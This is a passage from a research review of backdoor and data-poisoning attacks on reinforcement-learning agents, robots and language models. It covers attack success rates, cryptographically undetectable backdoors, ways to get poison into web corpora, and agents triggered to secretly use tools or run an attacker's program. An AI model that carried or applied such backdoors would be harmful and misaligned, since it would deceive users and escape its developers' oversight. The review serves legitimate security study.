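Rathbun and colleagues compared this attack with a version of TrojDRL that changes states and rewards but not actions. They measured attack success by adding the trigger to every state of a clean episode and computing the probability of the target action.

| Environment | Target action | Maximum poison rate | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets clean score, relative to a clean agent |
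|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Move right | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Q*bert | Move right | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a fall | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |

The paper claims poison rates below 0.05%, but the limit was 0.5% in half of the environments. Actual rates were often lower than the limit because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the success rate was 100%. In bitcoin trading, the actual rate fell to 0.0006%. The figures are averages over three training runs at each method's best setting, and SleeperNets had more settings to choose from.

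In Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time and the other method 57.2%, but this gap supports the theory less than it appears to. In those runs the researchers had switched off the term that cancels future rewards and used a bonus of 40 for both methods, so SleeperNets' advantage must have come from other parts of the attack, such as waiting for the episode to end. Car Racing is a better test of the theory because the attack succeeded there 22% to 23% of the time without the cancelling term and 97% to 100% with it.

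Highway Merge also shows how far practice can fall short of a theorem. The proof holds at any poison rate above zero, but when the researchers cut the limit from 0.5% to 0.1%, the attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 1.1%. The poisoned task still had the same best policy, but the agent didn't find it.

Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which also defeats the SleeperNets attack in many tasks because its formula can produce very large rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that unrestricted SleeperNets rewards in Q*bert ran from about −5 to +6, while ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. When they kept the rewards within the normal range, SleeperNets still succeeded every time in Breakout, but only 1.5% of the time in Highway Merge and never in Frogger.

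They proved that an attacker can regain the guarantee by falsifying actions too. The attacker finds steps where the agent's action led to a good result, then edits the record to show the trigger and the target action. The agent learns to credit the target action with a result that another action produced. The attack's success rate reached 100% in five of seven environments with normal-sized rewards, but only 61.6% in Highway Merge, even with 10% of steps poisoned. The proof assumes that the attacker knows which action is best, but in practice he has to estimate it.

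### Applying the proofs to language models

The theory is simpler when a language model gets one reward for a whole answer. The prompt can then be treated as the state and the complete answer as a single action. There is no future reward to cancel, so the attacker's formula reduces to 1 for the payload and 0 for anything else. Neither of the two counterexamples can arise. An attacker who controls this kind of reward can therefore use a fixed one and doesn't need the main invention in *SleeperNets*.

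It could matter for a coding agent that runs dozens of commands before a checker scores the result. A harmful command near the start may ruin the final score, much as the target action ends the survival game. Rathbun and colleagues also proved the stealth result for episodes of limited length, and their proof does not require discounting.

The assumption about triggers fits language-model attacks well when the trigger is a strange string of characters, which almost never appears in ordinary prompts. It fits less well when the trigger is a common phrase, because the phrase also appears in ordinary prompts and the model would then receive conflicting rewards for the same input. Rathbun and colleagues expect attacks to work despite this as long as the trigger is rare in ordinary training.

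Reaching the optimum is a more serious problem. A grid-world agent at first moves almost at random, so it soon tries the target action. A language model samples answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability, so it may never produce the payload and therefore never receive the reward for it.

Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, which changes the optimum. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that started with a one-in-a-million chance would end up at about 2%, even after perfect training. The theorem's guarantee of certainty doesn't hold under such a penalty, though a payload the model already produces fairly often could still become almost certain.

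*Beware Untrusted Simulators* proves that an attacker who supplies the training environment but cannot change the reward can still make obeying a trigger the best policy, as long as random behaviour is never optimal in the task. When the agent sees the trigger and doesn't take the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. Taking the target action has no penalty. A company that sells training environments to language-model developers might have similar power, but it would have to override the model's actions without anyone noticing.

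None of these theorems covers an attacker who can only place text where a developer will collect it, because pretraining has no reward for the attacker to alter. A poisoned document works more like the mislabelled stop sign, because it pairs an input with the wrong continuation.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the proofs on the attacker's side, a backdoor counts as stealthy if the model still performs well on its ordinary task. A defender can look for much more than a drop in performance, especially if she has the model's weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could go undetected however the model was inspected.

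In a hypothetical example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to change a few minor digits in any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Each application needs its own small change, which only the key reveals, so there is no single trigger to discover. Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

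The strength of the result depends on what the bank can inspect. If the bank can only feed in applications and read the decisions, the firm can backdoor any classifier. The firm adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and changes the decision if it is. The bank would have to forge a signature to find a triggered input by testing. Even someone who has seen many triggered applications could not make a new one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this result needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them.

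A bank that can read the network might spot the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the firm can still hide a backdoor from such a bank in two simple kinds of model. One, random Fourier features, passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and learns how to combine the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The bank has no efficient way to detect the backdoor, even if it examines the weights, the data and the random numbers.

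These two proofs rely on stronger assumptions. The Fourier version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof, which lets the bank read the network, needs weights drawn from a known random distribution. A pretrained language model's weights have no such known distribution, so the proof does not cover it. Later work by Kalavasis and colleagues extends undetectable backdoors to deep networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how it functions. The technique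 is still impractical, and an obfuscated language model would look odd enough to attract attention.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proves a stronger guarantee for deep networks, namely that no algorithm can distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one, even with unlimited computing power. The triggers are again slight changes to an input that alter the output. Such changes are easy to make to a photograph or a loan amount but harder to make to text, where a reader may notice even one changed token.

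So, in principle, no inspector can guarantee finding every backdoor. But this is little evidence of how often anyone will plant an undetectable one. The attacker in these proofs builds the model or controls its random numbers, and must be skilled in cryptography. Someone with that much access can usually fool a customer with a much simpler backdoor. Cryptographic backdoors become more attractive to attackers if defenders get good at catching the simple ones.

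### The limits of hiding a backdoor in training data

An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that he cannot protect his trigger with a secret key. If training on poisoned examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's own model won't learn it either.

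Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one version, the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered lists from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights. The models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists both the attacker's and the defender's models were only around 50% accurate, no better than chance.

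The proof assumes that the secret rule reaches the model only through the training labels, so it does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the model itself or with the random numbers. As another example of the difference, Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Editing a model before passing it on allows an attacker to hide a trigger in ways that are not possible by poisoning web pages.

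The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, but a developer may have none before an incident. If the trigger is one secret phrase, a single example already reveals it, and the theorem adds nothing. The theorem is more useful when the trigger is a general pattern, such as a style of writing, and investigators have collected several cases.

Kaneko also tried replacing the attacker's examples with trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that would switch on the hidden behaviour. The test triggers required several strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The difficulty was finding suitable examples, which the theorem assumes the defender already has.

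### Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

The owner of a model may be able to disable a backdoor even if it is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways. The owner could demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed training correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes far more computation than the training. It also doesn't help a customer who is paying the firm to choose the training method. The owner could instead train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a signature-based backdoor can survive this. Or she could add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. That works if she knows how large a change the attacker can make, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

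For reinforcement learning, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that a similar approach can work. The user has downloaded a backdoored policy and lacks the resources to train a new one. She runs it for a while in an environment she knows to be clean and records the states it visits. These states usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The defence keeps only the directions with a lot of variation, the "safe subspace", and removes everything else from each new state before passing it to the agent. For example, it would remove a trigger that consists of a grey patch in a corner that never changed during the clean run.

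*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the method to agents that manage mobile-phone networks, states the guarantee as

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{sanitised}}\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\;+\;\epsilon$$

The left side is the reward the defended agent loses under attack, compared with the best clean policy. States have $D$ dimensions, of which the defence keeps $d$. Each $\lambda_i$ measures how much ordinary states vary in one of the discarded directions. $L$ limits how sharply the policy can react to a small change in its input, and $\epsilon$ is the error from seeing only a limited number of clean states.

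The number of clean states required grows in proportion to $D/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ is 100 million. Real tasks can require far less clean data than this suggests. In the phone-network test, eight clean episodes were enough to restore the agent's performance completely.

The assumption about the trigger is harder to satisfy. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) states that the attacker may add a trigger only in the directions that the defence discards, but a real attacker has no reason to limit the trigger in this way. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) reports a test in Breakout with an in-distribution trigger, where the defence did not help the agent because the trigger resembled normal play and so lay inside the safe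 subspace.

Even an artificial patch can get past the defence. Rathbun and colleagues found that the defence cut the success of an ordinary patch in Q*bert to 18% while the agent still played well. They then ran the defence, saw what was left of the patch, and trained the agent to respond to that remnant. No setting of the defence then both stopped the attack and left the agent able to play. This does not contradict the theorem, because the remnant lies in directions that the defence keeps.

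The method also needs an environment that the victim knows to be clean, which she doesn't have if the attacker supplied the simulator. An attacker can build a trigger for a language model from common words in a normal order. The proof doesn't cover such a trigger, which would probably survive the filter for the same reason the Breakout trigger did.

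## Experiments with robots and with attackers who have less access

Results from toy agents face two common objections. The first is that a trigger that works on simulated pixels may fail in the physical world, where light, viewing angle and sensor noise keep changing. The second is that most of the attacks require access to the training machine, so that the attacker can rewrite the agent's observations and rewards. Researchers have since tested backdoors on real robots, as well as attacks by people who control only a dataset, a simulator, a piece of software or a finished model.

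### A printed patch on the floor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, attacked a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research laboratories. Its network set the robot's forward and turning speeds based on an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. The robot had to reach a goal in an indoor space with fixed obstacles. The attacker could change the camera image by putting a printed patch on the floor, but could not change the laser readings.

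The researchers trained a clean agent in a simulator and then trained it further with the patch added to 5% of the steps. The payload was to turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop. They used an image generator to produce many variants of the patch during training, and varied their size, brightness and contrast. They then ran the agents on the physical robot and compared their attack with three earlier ones at the same poison rate: TrojDRL, SleeperNets and BadRL, a 2024 attack that poisons only the most influential training steps. They repeated the comparison with two training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the related trust region policy optimisation (TRPO).

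| Attack | Clean success, PPO | Attack success rate, PPO | Clean success, TRPO | Attack success rate, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Attack success here is the share of trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after seeing the patch. The paper's tables do not give the number of trials.

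A backdoor learned in simulation can therefore work on a real robot. The new attack's success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when it used a single fixed patch instead of varied ones. Huang and colleagues think a fixed patch is unreliable because it appears alongside different laser readings each time. That is plausible, but none of their main experiments removes the laser readings or holds them constant. Varied patches might also help because a printed patch never looks quite the same twice.

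It is also unclear how much the physical world contributed to the older attacks' poor results. These attacks were designed for games with a few fixed actions, while the TurtleBot3 has continuous controls. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* reports that in three simulated tasks with continuous controls, an adapted SleeperNets succeeded at most 7.5% of the time and an adapted TrojDRL between 20% and 66%, so these attacks can fail even in simulation. Success rates for the same TurtleBot3 agents in simulation would separate the two causes, but Huang and colleagues report only the physical results.

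The attacker also has more power than the problem statement allows. Under that statement, the attacker cannot change the reward and can only put altered pictures in a small part of the training data. But the method also adds a training step that pushes the network directly towards the target behaviour, which an attacker with only that access could not do.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* gives the attacker less access, since he supplies the simulator but never sees the reward. The researchers trained a Turtlebot2 to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection, and a larger Fetch robot to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the camera, made of foam for the physical runs. When the foam shape was in view, the Turtlebot2 drove into the other robot, and the Fetch robot spun into a wall and dropped the ball.

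The paper lists attack success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for these tasks under "Real World Environments", but the researchers measured both rates in simulation. For the physical runs, they provide videos and plots of two runs per task, but no success rate. They also built the real arenas nearly identical to the simulated ones, with plain walls to hide the background. The physical runs show that such an attack can work on hardware, but not how often it would succeed.

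### An opponent's move as the trigger

Another agent's behaviour can serve as the trigger, so an attacker may not need to put anything in front of the camera. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four simulated contests (two races, a blocking game and a sumo match) between agents with four-legged or humanoid bodies. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time, which the rules allow. Like the in-distribution triggers in the grid worlds, this required no tampering with the victim's sensors.

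The payload was to lose as quickly as possible. The victim's network had a memory, so it could keep misbehaving after the opponent started moving again, but the memory faded, and if the victim lost slowly it might stop misbehaving before the game ended. Wang and colleagues trained one agent to lose fast, recorded its games along with those of a normal agent, and trained a single network to imitate both.

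The trigger cut the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the blocking game, the rate fell from 49.9% to 17.0%, and the victim lost the rest of the games. The largest drop was in the humanoid race, from 47.1% to 9.9%, but ties there rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. The victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, so an attacker who wanted to win this race would have done better without the trigger.

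The experiments also lack a control in which an agent without a backdoor faces an opponent that stands still. The baseline for each contest is a match between two normal agents. An opponent that stands still should normally help the victim, so the backdoor is the likely cause of the drop in performance, but an unfamiliar opponent can also confuse a normal agent.

Wang and colleagues then trained each victim on 1,000 normal games to test whether the backdoor survives further training. The victim's winning rate against the trigger rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the four-legged race, from 17.0% to 23.8% in the blocking game and from 10.9% to 22.5% in sumo, but fell from 9.9% to 5.0% in the humanoid race. Much longer training changed these rates by only about one point. They suspect that normal games hardly ever contain the trigger, so nothing in the training corrects the network's response to it.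 The same could be true of a language model whose later training data never contain the trigger.

This attack answers part of the first objection but not the second, because the attacker is a malicious developer who trains the whole victim. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies only another agent for the victim to train with. This agent sees only what an ordinary agent would see and can influence the victim only through its own moves. It infers what the victim has done and plays so that the victim earns more reward for the behaviour the attacker wants.

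### Poison in a published dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records that someone else has collected, each containing a situation, an action and a reward. Developers use it when trial and error would be slow or dangerous. An attacker without access to the training machine can poison the agent by publishing a poisoned dataset that a developer downloads and trains on.

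Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, tested this on three simulated walking or hopping robots and a simulated car. They changed 10% of the records in each dataset, or between 10,000 and 200,000 records, so that bad actions seemed to earn high rewards when the trigger was present. They then trained agents with nine algorithms, as a victim might.

Without the trigger, the agents scored 3.4% lower on average than agents trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, scores fell by an average of 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7% for the three robots and 47.4% for the car. These percentages are relative to the gap between the score in normal play and the score of an agent trained to do as badly as possible. They measure harm, so they can't be compared with the share of trials in which a robot takes an action the attacker chose.

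Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor. Scores with the trigger present rose by 3.4%, 8.1% and 1.2% in three of the tasks and fell by 0.9% in the fourth. This is stronger evidence that backdoors survive clean training than the *BACKDOORL* result, where such training undid part of the damage in three of four contests.

One of the nine algorithms, behavioural cloning, ignores the rewards and copies the actions in the records. On the one-legged hopping robot, the trigger cut the score of the agent trained this way by 86.4%. So an attacker who can't influence rewards can still plant a backdoor in an agent that learns by copying. A language model in pretraining also learns by copying, so this result is more relevant to poisoned text than the attacks on rewards are. But the attacker here poisoned one record in ten, a hundred times the share of pretraining text that Hu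 and colleagues allow their attacker.

The attacker in *BAFFLE* needs little access during training but may need more later. For the three robots, the trigger was a particular set of velocity readings, so an attacker would have to alter the robot's sensor data or make the robot move at those velocities. For the car, the trigger was a white patch in the corner of the camera image. Gong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a small sign on the road, but they tested only the simulated patch.

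### A tampered component and an edited model

Attackers can also target the software that developers download. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, describes two such attacks. In the first, the victim installs a tampered version of the rollout buffer, the component that stores an agent's recent experience during training. In the second, the attacker changes some of a finished model's weights and publishes the result, perhaps under a name close to the original. Changing the weights takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no training data. Researchers have also added backdoors to language models by editing their weights.

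The researchers tested both attacks in six Atari games, with 150 episodes per evaluation. Attack success is the share of actions in triggered episodes that matched the attacker's target. They also measured how much of a normal agent's score the backdoored agent kept without the trigger, and how much of the score it lost when the trigger appeared.

| Game | Component: clean score kept | Component: score lost when triggered | Component: attack success | Edited model: clean score kept | Edited model: score lost when triggered | Edited model: attack success |
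|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Q*bert | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% | 100% | 73.4% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100% | 94.4% | 75.6% | 100% |

The edited models responded to the trigger as intended almost every time. The tampered component worked well in three games and poorly in the others. In Breakout, the agent matched the target action 29.9% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from choosing at random among the game's four actions. The agents still lost a good part of their score, so the trigger disrupted their play without giving the attacker much control over it.

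*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* concludes that the component attack rivals TrojDRL, which had an attack success rate of only 26.9% in Breakout in these tests. But Kiourti and colleagues and *SleeperNets* both report rates of at least 99% for TrojDRL in that game. Such a large gap probably comes from differences in training or in how success was counted, and it makes TrojDRL a weak baseline here.

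The claim that these attacks need less access is convincing for the edited model, but for the component it depends on what counts as access. The attacker doesn't have to break in to the victim's machine, but his code still runs inside the training process, where it changes observations and rewards just as an intruder would. The researchers cite real cases of tampered software, including a malicious package that replaced a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. These were ordinary software attacks and did not plant backdoors in agents.

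If the victim trains a new agent with the same software, the new agent should also learn the backdoor, unless the victim has replaced the component. This is inferred from the design, not shown by experiment. For the edited models, the researchers tested two published defences. In Pong, both restored a TrojDRL agent to about 20 points out of a possible 21 but left the edited agent at about −20, close to the worst possible score.

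### Robots that run on language models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers typically start with a pretrained image-and-text model and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Attacks on such a robot therefore test a language model and a physical agent in one system, although the system learns by copying demonstrations rather than from reward.

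Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, planted backdoors in three of these models by altering 4% of the demonstrations. The trigger combined an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. It was meant to make the robot carry out an entire task chosen by the attacker, such as dropping food into a bin when the user had asked for something else. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the full sequence. In simulation, the average attack success rate was 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π0-fast. Results depended heavily on the task. OpenVLA's rate was 100% on one set of tasks and 19.2% on a more varied set.

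They then put π0-fast on a physical Franka robot arm and ran 200 trials. The attack succeeded 50% of the time, about as often as in simulation. The success rate of TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the gripper open, fell from 94% in simulation to 20% on the arm. Without the trigger, the arm with the new backdoor completed its ordinary task 60% of the time. The main results don't include an unpoisoned model on the same arm, so it is unclear how many of the failures were caused by the poisoning.

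Written triggers worked better than visible ones. In simulation, the attack's average success rate was 66.7% with a phrase alone, 46.2% with an object alone and 58.4% with both. This suggests that the language input may be easier to attack than the visual input, though someone has to get the phrase into the robot's instructions. The success rate rose at first during training and then fell, even though the poisoned demonstrations were still in the data.

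Some of the higher attack success rates in this field overstate the effect of the trigger. Li and colleagues report rates close to 100% for BadVLA, an attack that counts as successful whenever the robot fails its task. Without a trigger, one of their backdoored models completed only 19% of a hard set of tasks, which this measure would count as an 81% success rate for the attack.

The attacks do not always transfer between models either. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) rebuilt earlier attacks on another model in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*. Two of them failed, though at a lower poison rate than the rest, and a third worked on only one of two datasets. Other attacks in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) use everyday objects as triggers, with payloads ranging from general failure to a gradual drift off course.

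### The shortage of physical tests

Most of this research still takes place in simulation. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) reports attack success near 100% in 12 Atari games. The three physical studies described above used four robots in total, all in laboratories. Two measured success rates on the hardware, and only the Franka study reports how many trials it ran.

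These experiments show that backdoors can work outside a simulator, but there are too few of them to estimate how often an attack would succeed in a warehouse or on a road, where the attacker cannot arrange the surroundings to match those in training. None of them tested whether the backdoor would still work on the robot after its owner had trained it further on clean data.

The second objection no longer holds in general, since attacks using poisoned datasets, doctored simulators and edited models have all worked without a break-in. But the evidence that a backdoor survives clean training comes from *BACKDOORL*, where the attacker trained the whole model, and from *BAFFLE*, where the attacker supplied the entire dataset. Both attackers had far more control than someone who plants text on the web.

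## Experiments that poison a language model's pretraining data

The attacker with the least access can only publish text. For the attack to work, the text has to get into a training corpus, the model has to learn the backdoor from it, and the backdoor has to survive the developer's later training. Researchers have tested each step on language models, but rarely all three together.

### Getting text into a training corpus

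Early studies of poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so. The first is to buy expired domains. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets. The second is to edit Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to enter the snapshot before a volunteer removes it. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of articles.

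The researchers did not poison any data themselves, and they found no evidence that anyone else had used expired domains to do so. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted checks that each downloaded picture matches the original.

Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus. According to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind Olmo 3. An attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore control about 0.004% of the documents. Graf and colleagues looked instead at public comment sections, which appear on all sorts of websites. They estimated the chance that an attacker who tries to comment on a randomly chosen page gets the comment into the training data:

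$$P = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl and found that 3.4% had comments. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages would yield a poisoned document, so an attacker who wanted 250 in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million.

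Most of those attempts would take the attacker almost no effort, since he can skip any page that has no comment section. He would need to post about 6,300 comments. However, the researchers inserted their comments into stored copies of pages rather than posting them on live sites, so the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators. They also tested only one set of data filters. Their method can also show that a route of attack is unlikely to work. For example, poisoned advertisements would almost never reach a text corpus, because the raw page that a typical crawler saves does not include them.

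### From a percentage to a count

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining data and follow the effects through post-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which the model would write gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with a harmful request when triggered. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or false facts.

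Every backdoor except the harmful-request one still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it survived when only 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of tokens.

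*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching the amount of data to model size. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

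The payload was again gibberish, which makes the model useless while the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict. They found that text was visibly damaged once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

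The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect on both models was about the same.

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus helps the attacker by offering more places to put them. A larger corpus would protect the developer only if the number of documents needed grew with it, as it would if the attack required a fixed percentage. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, argues that experiments based on percentages are unrealistic for large models because they assume amounts of poisoned text that would probably never exist. It also limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

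The number of poisoned examples needed could stay constant across model sizes because two effects cancel out, since larger models see more clean text but also learn from fewer examples. Dilution seems to matter little even by itself, because in the extra runs the attack worked about equally well on models of the same size trained on half and twice the data. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when triggered. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

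In fine-tuning, they fitted a curve to the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-\left(0.86^{\beta}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. According to this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The curve describes only the range they tested, and they warn that other equations would fit about as well.

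In fine-tuning, poisoned examples worked best when the researchers spread them evenly, and mostly failed when they put them all at the start. Kiourti and colleagues had found the same with their Atari agents, so this result carries over, at least in direction.

### A different payload needs a different number

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, but it depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models to agree to a request whenever a certain word appeared. The attack became reliable at about 50 poisoned examples, for models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

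*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent use one of its software tools without telling the user. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The attack therefore needed at least 15 times as many examples as the one by Tan and colleagues. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so the result is weaker evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant.

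The payload probably also affects whether a backdoor survives later training. Souly and colleagues tried to remove the language-switching backdoor from Pythia, though they did not put their 72 models through post-training. Further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly, while training on German questions with English answers cut its success rate almost to zero. The German questions were an easy test for the defender because they directly counteracted the payload. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't write such examples on purpose.

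The same reasoning may explain why Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor disappeared. That backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and safety training teaches a model to refuse them. Safety training does not teach a model how to respond to an odd string of characters in an ordinary request.

### A command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's program, which is more dangerous than writing gibberish because it can give the attacker control of the user's computer. They trained three models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. At the main poison rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens came from the attacker. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference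 training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The payload was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker has to plant. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths might appear on that company's own machines.

Hu and colleagues also wrote the poison in two forms. Some documents were transcripts of an agent that saw the trigger and responded with the payload. Others were ordinary technical prose, in the style of manuals or forum answers, that stated the connection between trigger and payload as a fact. With the ordinary trigger, the attack on the finished 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 92.7% of the time after the prose and 3.2% after the transcripts. They suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of responses more easily than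 a belief, but they did not test this explanation. No one could have predicted the difference between prose and transcripts from grid-world experiments, because grid-world agents learn only from experience and cannot read a statement about how they should behave.

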